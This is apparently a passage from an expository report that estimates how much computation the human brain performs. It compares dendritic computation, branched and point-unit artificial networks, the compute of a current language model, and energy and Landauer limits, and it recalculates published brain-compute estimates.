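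Performance may also depend on the timing of the inputs. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) describes a simulated neuron that fired in response to moderate input spread over time but stopped firing when the input was too strong, because its voltage stayed high and blocked further spikes. This behavior is enough to compute exclusive-or. The effect depended on when the inputs arrived rather than where, so a neuron might compute this function without carefully placed synapses.

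Solving these tasks does not show that the neuron performs a large amount of computation. A program can solve 10-bit parity in about 13 FLOPs by adding the inputs and checking whether the total is odd, whereas imitating the neuron with the smallest Branch-ELM takes 4,810 FLOPs per millisecond. A random Boolean function can require a large table of answers, but looking up an entry takes hardly any arithmetic. Such tasks are hard for a point neuron because of its form, and a few extra nonlinear operations can remove the difficulty.

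The ELM gives a rough idea of what a unit about as complex as a neuron can learn when all of it can be trained. Spieler and colleagues tested it on Pathfinder, a task of judging whether a path connects two dots in an image, where guessing would score 50 per cent. With 25 memory units, slightly more than it needed to imitate the simulated neuron, the ELM scored 63 per cent. It reached 72 per cent with 150 units and about 96,000 parameters, while a six-layer network of another type scored 95 per cent with 1.1 million parameters. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions about biological neurons from such results, because the ELM learns by a method that neurons probably cannot use.

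## Artificial networks built from simple units and from dendrite-like units

A single point neuron cannot compute exclusive-or, but three point neurons arranged in two layers can. Testing a single neuron therefore shows what dendrites add to that neuron, but not what a whole network would lose without them. Engineers can compare whole networks by building artificial ones from simple units, units with branches or units with internal memory, and training them all on the same task.

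### What simple units achieve

A standard artificial unit is a point neuron, which applies a fixed rule, such as replacing negative values with zero, to a weighted sum of its inputs. It usually has no memory of its own. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, trace this design to early neural-network theory and note that modern architectures have largely kept it. Language models add an operation called attention, which multiplies the outputs of some units by those of others, so one part of a text can determine how much influence another part has. A point neuron cannot multiply its inputs together, so these networks do more than apply fixed rules to weighted sums. A FLOP count can still include attention, because it consists of ordinary multiplications and additions.

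Networks of this kind now solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Outside mathematics, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict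 the future* (2026).

People contributed to the mathematical results. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Still, the networks did a large share of work that generations of experts had failed to do, so abstract reasoning at that level evidently does not require units with dendrites.

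### The compute of one current model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because its weights are public. Moonshot AI released them in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the model 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Moonshot AI's download listing, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its speed as 77 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one.

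Each weight in use takes two FLOPs per token, so

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models divide most of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups at a time. If Kimi used all its parameters for every token, it would need

2 × 2.8 × 10¹² × 77 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,

which is less than half of 10¹⁵, the top of the baseline range for the brain. The true figure is lower if only some parameters are active. It is higher for the "Highspeed" version that Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes as two to three times as fast. The 3 per cent in the table is an assumed share, to show how much the use of experts can matter.

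| Assumption | FLOP/s | Share of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters active, 77 tokens per second | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 43% |
| All parameters active, two to three times as fast | 0.9–1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 86–129% |
| 3 per cent of parameters active, 77 tokens per second | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1.3% |

The formula leaves out the compute for reading the user's input and for attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. The estimate also depends on how fast the model writes. Artificial Analysis converts a million tokens to about 1,500 pages, which means the model writes a page every nine seconds. At one page every ten minutes, closer to a human pace, it would need at most 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. But the model produces long reasoning before it answers, so at that pace it would be slower than a person at many tasks.

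The model's total is similar to the brain's baseline, even though it has 36 to 360 times fewer weights than the brain has synapses, because it can use each weight 77 times per second. An average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second.

AI systems also solve their hardest problems with many streams of text rather than one. Suppose each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had used 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the upper figure for Kimi at normal speed. Together they would have used 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in 88 hours. A brain that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 43 years to do as much, or 1.3 years if only 3 per cent of the model's parameters were active. OpenAI's model may use more or less compute than Kimi, and none of these figures includes training.

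The fluid-flow proof is therefore good evidence that simple units are enough for such work, but poor evidence that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. A single brain is also an unfair comparison, since many mathematicians had worked on the problem for years without solving it.

### Branches that save parameters

If dendrites let the brain do more with each operation, a machine without them would need extra FLOPs to match it. Researchers can measure that advantage by giving artificial units branches. Chavlis and Poirazi did this for image classification in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). In their network, each dendrite receives 16 pixels and feeds one cell body. They compared this network with an ordinary one that has the same number of layers and units, but in which every unit receives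 all the outputs of the previous layer.

On five sets of small images, the branched networks used 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ordinary ones to match their best accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, the branched networks' best score was 57 per cent, against 49 per cent for the control. Both scores are low compared with those of convolutional networks, which also consist of simple units and exceed 90 per cent on the same images.

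An ordinary network with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and ten outputs has about 535,000 weights. A branched network with 512 dendrites and 256 cell bodies has about 11,300: 8,192 from pixels to dendrites, 512 from dendrites to cell bodies, and 2,560 from cell bodies to outputs. The branched network is 47 times smaller because it lacks most of the connections, so a fair control should lack them too.

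As a control, Chavlis and Poirazi also compared their branched networks with randomly connected sparse networks that sampled the image in the same way. The branched networks kept an advantage, but a smaller one. They no longer needed fewer parameters when every dendrite received the whole image. They also did not reduce arithmetic during training, because the software stored the missing connections as zeros and reset them after every step, which added FLOPs.

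*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, which Poirazi co-wrote, reports a stricter test on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The team gave the units of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, 4, 16 or 64 branches. To keep the number of parameters and operations the same, they cut the number of units to a half, a quarter or an eighth. Accuracy stayed about the same as long as the network kept at least a quarter of its units. The result was similar after the team removed 85 per cent of the parameters. They conclude that the gains in earlier studies probably came from sparse connections rather than from the nonlinear branches.

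The branched ResNet had one advantage in that its fewer units produced fewer outputs to store and move. On current chips, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A FLOP count does not include this saving. For an estimate of brain-equivalent compute, the more important result is that point neurons needed no extra arithmetic to do what the branched units did.

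### When branches help and when they hurt

In November 2026, Safaai and colleagues tested networks whose branches receive both excitatory and inhibitory inputs. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, compared two rules for combining them:

additive: u = E − I + C

shunting: u = (E + C)/(1 + E + I + G).

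E and I are the branch's excitatory and inhibitory inputs, C is the weighted input from branches farther out, and G is the sum of the weights on those branches. Under the shunting rule, inhibition divides the signal instead of subtracting from it, much as open inhibitory channels in a real dendrite let current escape. An S-shaped function then turns u into the branch's output.

On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of connections, branched neurons were more accurate than unbranched ones in small populations. The advantage shrank as the population grew. With 64 neurons of 1,200 connections each, neurons with a single level of branches were slightly more accurate than unbranched ones under the additive rule, but not clearly more accurate under the shunting rule. Arranging the same 120 branches in several successive levels, with equal numbers of connections and parameters, did not improve accuracy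 on clean images.

Strong noise reversed the result, so that unbranched neurons did better. A unit that adds up many inputs averages out their random errors, which a small branch cannot do. With the shunting rule, spreading a neuron's 6,000 connections over two large compartments instead of 120 small ones raised accuracy under strong noise by 13.9 percentage points. Random transmitter release makes real synapses noisy, so small dendritic subunits may have a similar drawback in the brain.

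Safaai and colleagues also replaced two large layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with branched ones. The original layers have about 54.5 million weights, and the branched replacement kept 1,376,320 parameters after training. At that size, the shunting version was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary sparse network that also learned which connections to keep. But every replacement was less accurate than the original AlexNet. Removing weights from the original layers and retraining them gave about the same accuracy as the branched version with a similar number of active weights.

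A network that learns where to place its connections is also larger during training than afterward, because it must store all the candidate connections. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network of 64 branched neurons trained 47.2 million parameters, compared with 396,122 for its unbranched counterpart.

The team also replaced the signals from all the outermost branches with constant average values. Accuracy fell by 26.1 percentage points in the shunting network and by only 1.2 in the additive network, although the two had performed almost equally well when intact. An additive network with no branches was slightly more accurate than the intact shunting one. Silencing dendrites can therefore greatly impair a network that relies on them, even when the task does not require them. Similarly, when Xu Ninglong's group silenced the apical dendrites of mice, the animals' choice signals weakened, but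 this does not by itself show that the task requires those dendrites.

### More units or more complex ones

Giving a unit several decaying memories can also make it more complex. Spieler, Martius and Levina built networks from units of this kind, ELM neurons, which can imitate a simulated pyramidal cell. They could change the number of units and the complexity of each unit separately, and so ask how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between the two.

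They used two tasks. In SHD-Adding, the network receives two spoken digits, converted into spikes on 700 channels, and must give their sum. In Enwik8, it predicts the next character of Wikipedia text. Adding units improved performance on both tasks, and so did adding memories to each unit. With a fixed number of parameters, the best networks had an intermediate number of units, each with an intermediate number of memories. On Enwik8, the best combination was 512 units with 15 memories each, or 1,024 units with 25 memories each when the network had four times as many parameters. Intermediate numbers were also best when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead, so the advantage applies to computation as well as storage.

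Their explanation treats each unit as a noisy channel. The information that N units carry about the task is

½ × the sum of log₂(1 + s·i^(−β)), for i from 1 to N.

Here s is each unit's signal-to-noise ratio, which rises with the unit's complexity, and β describes how quickly additional units start to repeat what others already represent. As an example, suppose that β = 1 and that doubling a unit's complexity quadruples s but halves the number of units the budget allows.

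| Units | s for each unit | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 3.06 bits |
| 2 | 16 | 3.63 bits |
| 1 | 64 | 3.01 bits |

Eight simple units are too noisy, and a single complex unit has no other units to add to its signal. The best point between these extremes depends on the assumed numbers. In the real networks, it depended on the connections and the range of memory timescales.

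The best number of memories depends on the size of the network. At the smaller budget it was 15, the same as in the smallest ELM neuron that closely imitated a pyramidal cell, and the number of branches was almost the same too. This match seems to support complex neurons, but at four times the budget the best number was 25. Spieler and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of units. They expect this rule to fail at around 70 memories on Enwik8, when further complexity stops reducing a unit's noise. Neither the match nor the rule gives a reliable figure for a brain with 86 billion neurons.

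All these networks consisted of ELM neurons, and the "simple" units were ELM neurons with few memories, not the standard units of a language model. The study uses 0.97 bits per character, an earlier transformer's score, as the practical limit on Enwik8, and its own networks remained above that (lower is better). The results therefore show how to divide resources within one family of networks, but not that the family outperforms ordinary ones. Preliminary tests on transformers did find a similar trade-off between the number and size of attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel.

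Organising a unit's inputs can partly replace complexity inside the unit. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) gave each ELM neuron inputs from either neighbouring sound frequencies or a random selection, with the same number of connections. Networks with neighbouring frequencies recognised spoken digits more accurately, but this advantage shrank as the team added memories to each neuron, and it disappeared at the highest numbers tested. In a gesture-recognition task, where the useful grouping was by direction of motion, the gap narrowed but did not close. Real sensory neurons often have such organised inputs, so they may need less internal complexity than neurons in a randomly wired network.

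### What success and failure can show

Enough simple units can imitate a complex neuron, as the surrogate networks did, so the success of AI systems does not show that real neurons are simple. A language model might need many units to do the work of one neuron. Besides handling mathematics and text, a brain controls a body, processes sight and sound continuously and keeps learning throughout life. The compute a model uses to write text is weak evidence of the compute those other tasks require.

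More elaborate units might help with tasks that machines do badly, but the poor performance may have another cause, such as the training data or the learning method. Chavlis and Poirazi say that brains do better at continual learning, which means learning new things without losing old ones. They tested a related problem by showing their networks images of clothing one category at a time. The best branched network scored 59.7 per cent and the ordinary one 28.5 per cent. But the ordinary network scores about 89 per cent when it sees the categories mixed together, so much of its failure came from the order of training. The branched network had fewer parameters than the ordinary one, so its advantage did not come from being larger.

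In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) designed a task that a single layer of ordinary units cannot solve. The network must classify sets of 200 signals by which ones rise and fall together, because each signal on its own looks the same in every category. Four branched neurons with 280 synapses each learned the task when they could also move their synapses between branches. A standard statistical method that compares pairs of signals can solve it too, so the task requires interactions between inputs but not dendrites specifically.

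Poirazi, whose work has done much to establish the case for dendritic computation, draws a similar distinction in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Smarter wiring*, a September 2026 interview. Asked about open questions, Poirazi wanted to know whether there is a complex function that a brain cannot perform without dendrites, and added that "we haven't seen any evidence of this". Such a function would justify a higher compute estimate only if a network of ordinary units needed many more FLOPs to perform it.

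## Limits set by the brain's energy use

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up roughly 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). This energy supply limits how often neurons can fire and how many digital operations the brain could be performing, so it is a useful check on the highest compute estimates.

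### How many spikes the cortex can afford

Each spike lets sodium into the cell and potassium out, and the synapses it reaches let in more ions. Pumps in the membrane then restore the balance using ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. The cortex consumes about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, based on scans. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, this yields 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.

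| Step in Lennie's calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Total supply | 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP per minute |
| Half of this, for pumping ions | 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP per minute |
| Pumping that keeps resting cells charged | 1.3 × 10²¹ ATP per minute |
| Remainder for spikes | 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP per minute |
| Remainder for each of 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons | 3.4 × 10⁸ ATP per second |
| Pumping needed after one spike | 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP |
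| **Affordable rate** | **0.16 spikes per second** |

If a strong signal means ten spikes in 200 ms, only one neuron in 312 can send such a signal at any moment. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps used 40 per cent of the supply instead of half, the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60 per cent it would rise to 0.30. Lennie reached 0.94 by combining several assumptions that all allow a higher rate. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) concludes from this analysis that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

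Lennie also assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, compared with 7,000 in the BioNumbers database. With 7,000, each spike uses less energy, and the average firing rate rises to about 0.23 spikes per second. But each spike also reaches fewer synapses, so the cortex's total falls from about 5 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second. Both totals are within the baseline range.

Newer measurements suggest that spikes use less energy than Lennie assumed. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum, though older budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle transmitter. Even if spikes used no energy travelling along axons and dendrites, Lennie's estimate of the average firing rate would rise only to about 0.27 spikes per second, because the currents at the receiving synapses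 account for more than half of the total energy use.

A more recent energy budget gives a similar range. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) puts the grey matter's ATP consumption at 3.09 watts, or 1.94 × 10⁹ molecules per neuron per second, about a third less than Lennie's figure. It attributes about 16 per cent of this to producing spikes and sending them along axons. Using Lennie's estimate of the energy those processes need per spike, that share supports 0.34 spikes per second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a lower figure for rodents, 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP molecules per spike. If that figure is multiplied by 2.5, Lennie's allowance for longer human axons and dendrites, the same share supports about one spike per second. The 16 per cent share is the weakest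 part of this check, since such budgets rely on rodent data and an assumed firing rate, but the baseline range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second still looks reasonable for the cortex.

### What frequent dendritic spikes would cost

In Lennie's energy budget, a spike's passage through the dendrites uses about 1.4 × 10⁸ ATP molecules, or 6 per cent of the spike's total energy. The axon accounts for 33 per cent and the currents at receiving synapses for 52 per cent. A dendritic spike that stays inside the cell avoids both of these larger energy uses. If it covers a hundredth of the dendrites, it should use about 1.4 × 10⁶ ATP molecules, so a neuron could produce some 1,700 such spikes with the energy of one ordinary spike.

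That is little energy, but it adds up at the median of 12.8 dendritic spikes per second that Moore and colleagues recorded in moving rats. If every stretch of a human neuron's dendrites spiked at that rate, the cell would need 1.8 × 10⁹ ATP per second. This is over five times what Lennie's budget leaves for spikes, and nearly the cell's entire supply in the 2026 budget. A rat neuron has shorter dendrites and would need about a third of its supply. So at most a minority of human dendritic branches could be that active at once. An average of 1.2 dendritic spikes per second throughout a human neuron's dendrites would use half of what Lennie's budget leaves for spikes.

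These figures assume that a dendritic spike lets in as much sodium per unit of membrane as an ordinary spike travelling back from the cell body. Calcium spikes may use more energy, because pumps use one ATP to remove either one calcium ion or three sodium ions, which makes the ATP use per unit of charge 1.5 times as high for calcium. Yi, Fan and Wang (2019), in *Metabolic Cost of Dendritic Ca2+ Action Potentials in Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, simulated calcium spikes and found that removing calcium from the dendrites took more ATP than removing sodium from the cell body. But in Lennie's budget the cell body accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the energy an ordinary spike uses, so this comparison does not show that calcium spikes add much to the neuron's total energy use. Yi and colleagues also note that one of their two models had artificially high calcium channel densities.

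Energy therefore limits how often branches can spike, but it places a weaker limit on local rules that involve no spike. For example, a branch needs no additional current to saturate.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Physics sets a more general limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the entropy of the memory. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the device must release heat. At absolute temperature T, the minimum is

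kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and 310 kelvin is body temperature. With 20 watts, the brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith reaches the same figure, and notes that 25 to 40 per cent of the energy probably goes to maintenance rather than signalling. Excluding that share lowers the limit to 4–5 × 10²¹.

*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives 1.6 × 10²² instead, because it puts the energy per erasure at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is kT times the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301), but the formula uses the natural logarithm (0.693). Sandberg states the formula correctly elsewhere, so this looks like a calculation error. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) independently gives 2.968 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

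The factor of 2.3 affects one of Sandberg's comparisons. Simulating a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment at every synapse would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. Sandberg calculated that the brain's energy would allow 16.6 erasures per FLOP, but the correct constant allows only seven, which is too few even for 8-bit arithmetic.

### Three erasures per operation

The seven-layer surrogate network gave the highest estimate for the whole brain, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this rate gives 10⁻²⁰ joules per FLOP, enough to erase about three bits. In the 2026 budget, a single cortical neuron has 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts for 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is almost the same energy per FLOP.

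Three erasures are too few for ordinary digital arithmetic. A FLOP takes two n-bit numbers and returns one, so the device erases at least n bits unless it keeps an input. Real circuits also discard intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient digital multipliers erase 8n² bits per multiplication.

| Precision | Most FLOP/s on 20 W, losing only n bits each | Most multiplications per second, losing 8n² bits each |
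|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8 bits | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 32 bits | 2 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

The estimate of 2 × 10²¹ is above every entry, and the brain's components operate far from these limits. The table below compares energy per operation. The figure for a synaptic event combines Lennie's energy figures for synaptic currents and transmitter with the 2026 budget's value for ATP. The figure for addition comes from *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

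| Event or operation | Joules | Equivalent in bit erasures |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP, if the brain performs 2 × 10²¹ per second | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 |
| One ion crossing a neuron's membrane | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6 |
| Breakdown of one ATP molecule | 9.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 33 |
| One FLOP, if the brain performs 10¹⁷ per second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 67,000 |
| One synaptic event | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.7 million |
| One FLOP, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ per second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.7 million |
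| One 32-bit addition on a chip, without fetching the numbers | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.7 million |

To reach the surrogate estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the brain would have to get ten FLOPs from every ATP molecule, using about half the energy of a single ion crossing the membrane for each FLOP. Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, that would limit it to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a hundred times less than the surrogate estimate. This limit rests on a judgment about biological machinery rather than a law of physics.

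A device can avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing information. In reversible computing, every step preserves enough information to reconstruct its input. The hardware must also lose almost no energy to friction, resistance or diffusion, which engineers have found extremely hard to achieve. Neurons are warm, rely on diffusion and boost their signals to overcome noise, all of which waste energy. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whom Carlsmith interviewed, thinks that some nearly reversible process in the brain is possible, but sees no evidence of anything in biology like what engineers in the field are trying to build.

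Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, nevertheless put the brain's energy efficiency at up to 79 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* takes this to mean that the brain computes at just 1.26 times the Landauer limit. But the figure depends on the 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s predicted by Ma and Guo's own model, a rate nobody has measured. If each operation erases 128 bits, the minimum power is 2.4 watts, which is 79 per cent of 3 watts but only 12 per cent of the brain's total of about 20 watts. Sandberg warned in 2016 that assuming a number of operations and then calculating their energy "will give you any answer you want". Measurements of synaptic signalling show that each event uses millions of times the Landauer limit, which suggests that the brain is far less efficient than Ma and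 Guo estimate.

### Cheap to run, expensive to simulate

The energy argument makes it very unlikely that the brain performs 2 × 10²¹ irreversible digital operations per second. A computer might still need that many to imitate the brain, because the brain's own operations need not be digital. An analog device computes with physical quantities such as voltages and currents, and it can do some steps with almost no extra components. For example, two currents add when they flow into the same wire. Carlsmith cites a comparison in which multiplying two 8-bit quantities takes 4 to 8 transistors in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one. The voltage across a leaky membrane decays exponentially on its own, whereas a program might need ten FLOPs to calculate the exponential.

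In principle, simulating a process can take arbitrarily more energy than the process itself uses. A glass of still water at room temperature consumes no power, but no computer could track each of its molecules. The mortar in Carlsmith's old bridge limits how many bricks a replacement needs only if the old bridge was also made of brick. Likewise, the brain's energy use limits how much computation a replacement needs only if the brain itself works by the same kind of operations.

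The energy limit sets an upper bound on the compute needed to imitate the brain only if each useful step in the brain uses at least the energy of erasing one bit, and one FLOP is enough to capture that step. The high energy use of synaptic events supports the first assumption. The second is less certain, since a single physical step might take many FLOPs to reproduce. Carlsmith finds both plausible and considers a requirement above 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s very unlikely, but relies more on the inefficiency of the brain's hardware than on Landauer's limit.

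Energy use is an equally uncertain guide to how much compute learning needs. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* estimates that changing synaptic strengths uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent as much energy as a neuron's electrical activity when synapses have little noise, though the share becomes substantial when they are noisier. A small share is weak evidence that learning adds little computation, because chemical reactions that use little energy can still take many FLOPs to model.

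### Noise and useful precision

An imitation of the brain does not have to reproduce details that are lost in the brain's own noise. Heat alone makes the voltage across a membrane fluctuate, with a standard deviation of √(kT/C), where C is the membrane's capacitance. For a stretch of dendrite 40 micrometres long and 0.9 micrometres wide, with a typical capacitance of 1.2 microfarads per square centimetre, this is about 0.06 mV. The voltage can vary over about 70 mV, so it has at most about 1,200 distinguishable levels, or 10 bits. Random channel opening and transmitter release reduce the useful precision further.

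A neuron can average out random release, but this takes a lot of energy. If each release succeeds half the time, estimating a quantity to within 10 per cent takes about 100 synaptic events, and estimating it to within 1 per cent takes about 10,000. At 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per event, the energy rises from 8 × 10⁻¹³ to 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A digital circuit needs only three or four more bits for the same improvement. Analog signalling is therefore energy-efficient when rough answers are good enough. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* finds an energy advantage for random release in a model network trained to recognise objects.

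Noise weakens the analog objection because much of the computation in an exact simulation reproduces details that would differ if the brain repeated the same task. But lower precision reduces the number of operations only if the noise also allows longer time-steps or lets one variable represent many neurons.

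## Brain-compute estimates recalculated under each view of synapses and dendrites

Published estimates of brain compute range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Carlsmith collected more than twenty of them. Some of the spread reflects disagreement about how much processing synapses and dendrites do, but much of it comes from different synapse counts, firing rates and levels of detail.

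### What published estimates allow for each signal

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by a firing rate and counts one operation per synaptic event. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle assumed 10¹⁵ synapses and ten impulses per second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) assumed the same number of synapses but one spike per second, which gives 10¹⁵. The tenfold difference comes from the assumed firing rates, since both estimates count one operation per synaptic event.

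Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed about 50 FLOPs per synaptic event: at least one for applying the synaptic weight, 40 for the time course of the current and at least 10 for learning. With 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses and five spikes per second, this comes to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which Sarpeshkar presents as a lower bound. The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover nonlinear interactions in dendrites, and arrived at 10¹⁹ calculations per second as an upper bound for simulating a person.

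The last column below applies each allowance to the same number of events, which removes the disagreement about rates. It uses 10¹⁴ events per second, the middle of the baseline range. This is the number that 10¹¹ neurons would receive if each had 1,000 inputs firing once per second.

| Estimate | Events per second | Operations per event | Published total | Total at 10¹⁴ events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
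| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Sarpeshkar | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 50 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 1,000 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, for transmission | 10¹³–10¹⁵ | 1–100 | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁶ |

Kurzweil assumed that each of 10¹⁴ connections carries about 200 signals per second, far more than the brain's energy supply allows. Correcting this rate lowers his total a hundredfold, with no change to the allowance for dendrites.

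The allowance of 1,000 is easier to defend because it is close to the 1,500 FLOPs per event needed to calculate the NMDA receptors' voltage gate separately at each synapse. Kurzweil's figure is therefore about right if every synapse has its own local voltage, but far too high if neighbouring synapses share one.

The philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) counted proteins instead of synapses and estimated 10²¹ calculations per second. The passage Carlsmith quotes gives the number of proteins as "a billion times 100 billion, or 10¹⁷", but that product is 10²⁰. With 10¹⁷ proteins, the total implies that each one performs 10,000 calculations per second. Upinder Bhalla's review of chemical computation suggests about a million computations per second for a whole neuron, or 10¹⁷ per second for 10¹¹ neurons. The two totals differ by a factor of 10,000, although both treat the chemistry as computation.

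Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) gave a separate figure for each level of detail at which someone might simulate a brain.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Metabolome (the cell's small molecules) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

These figures depend on how many variables the simulation has and how often it updates them. Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't match the method used elsewhere in the list, which would give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10¹⁵ entities, 10 FLOPs per entity per step and 1,000 steps per second). In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary detail lies somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million,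 and the workshop's attendees are not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

### How a branching tree limits the arithmetic

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that dendrites might add little computation because they are shaped like trees. Many kinds of dendritic computation amount to applying a nonlinear rule to the sum of some of the neuron's inputs. Each input follows a single path through the tree to the cell body, which limits how many separate sums the neuron can form.

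Carlsmith's toy neuron, with 1,000 inputs, needs 1,010 FLOPs without dendrites. Each dendritic subunit adds 11, ten for its nonlinear rule and one for adding its output at the cell body, so a neuron with m subunits needs

1,000 + 11m + 10 FLOPs.

The most elaborate tree would apply a rule wherever two branches meet. Joining 1,000 inputs two at a time takes 999 junctions, because each junction merges two branches into one. At 11 FLOPs per junction, the total is 10,989 FLOPs, about 11 times the point neuron's total.

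The limit of 11 depends on how many FLOPs the nonlinear rule takes. If the rule took one FLOP, like replacing negative values with zero, the same tree would only double the arithmetic. If it took 100, the arithmetic would increase about 92-fold.

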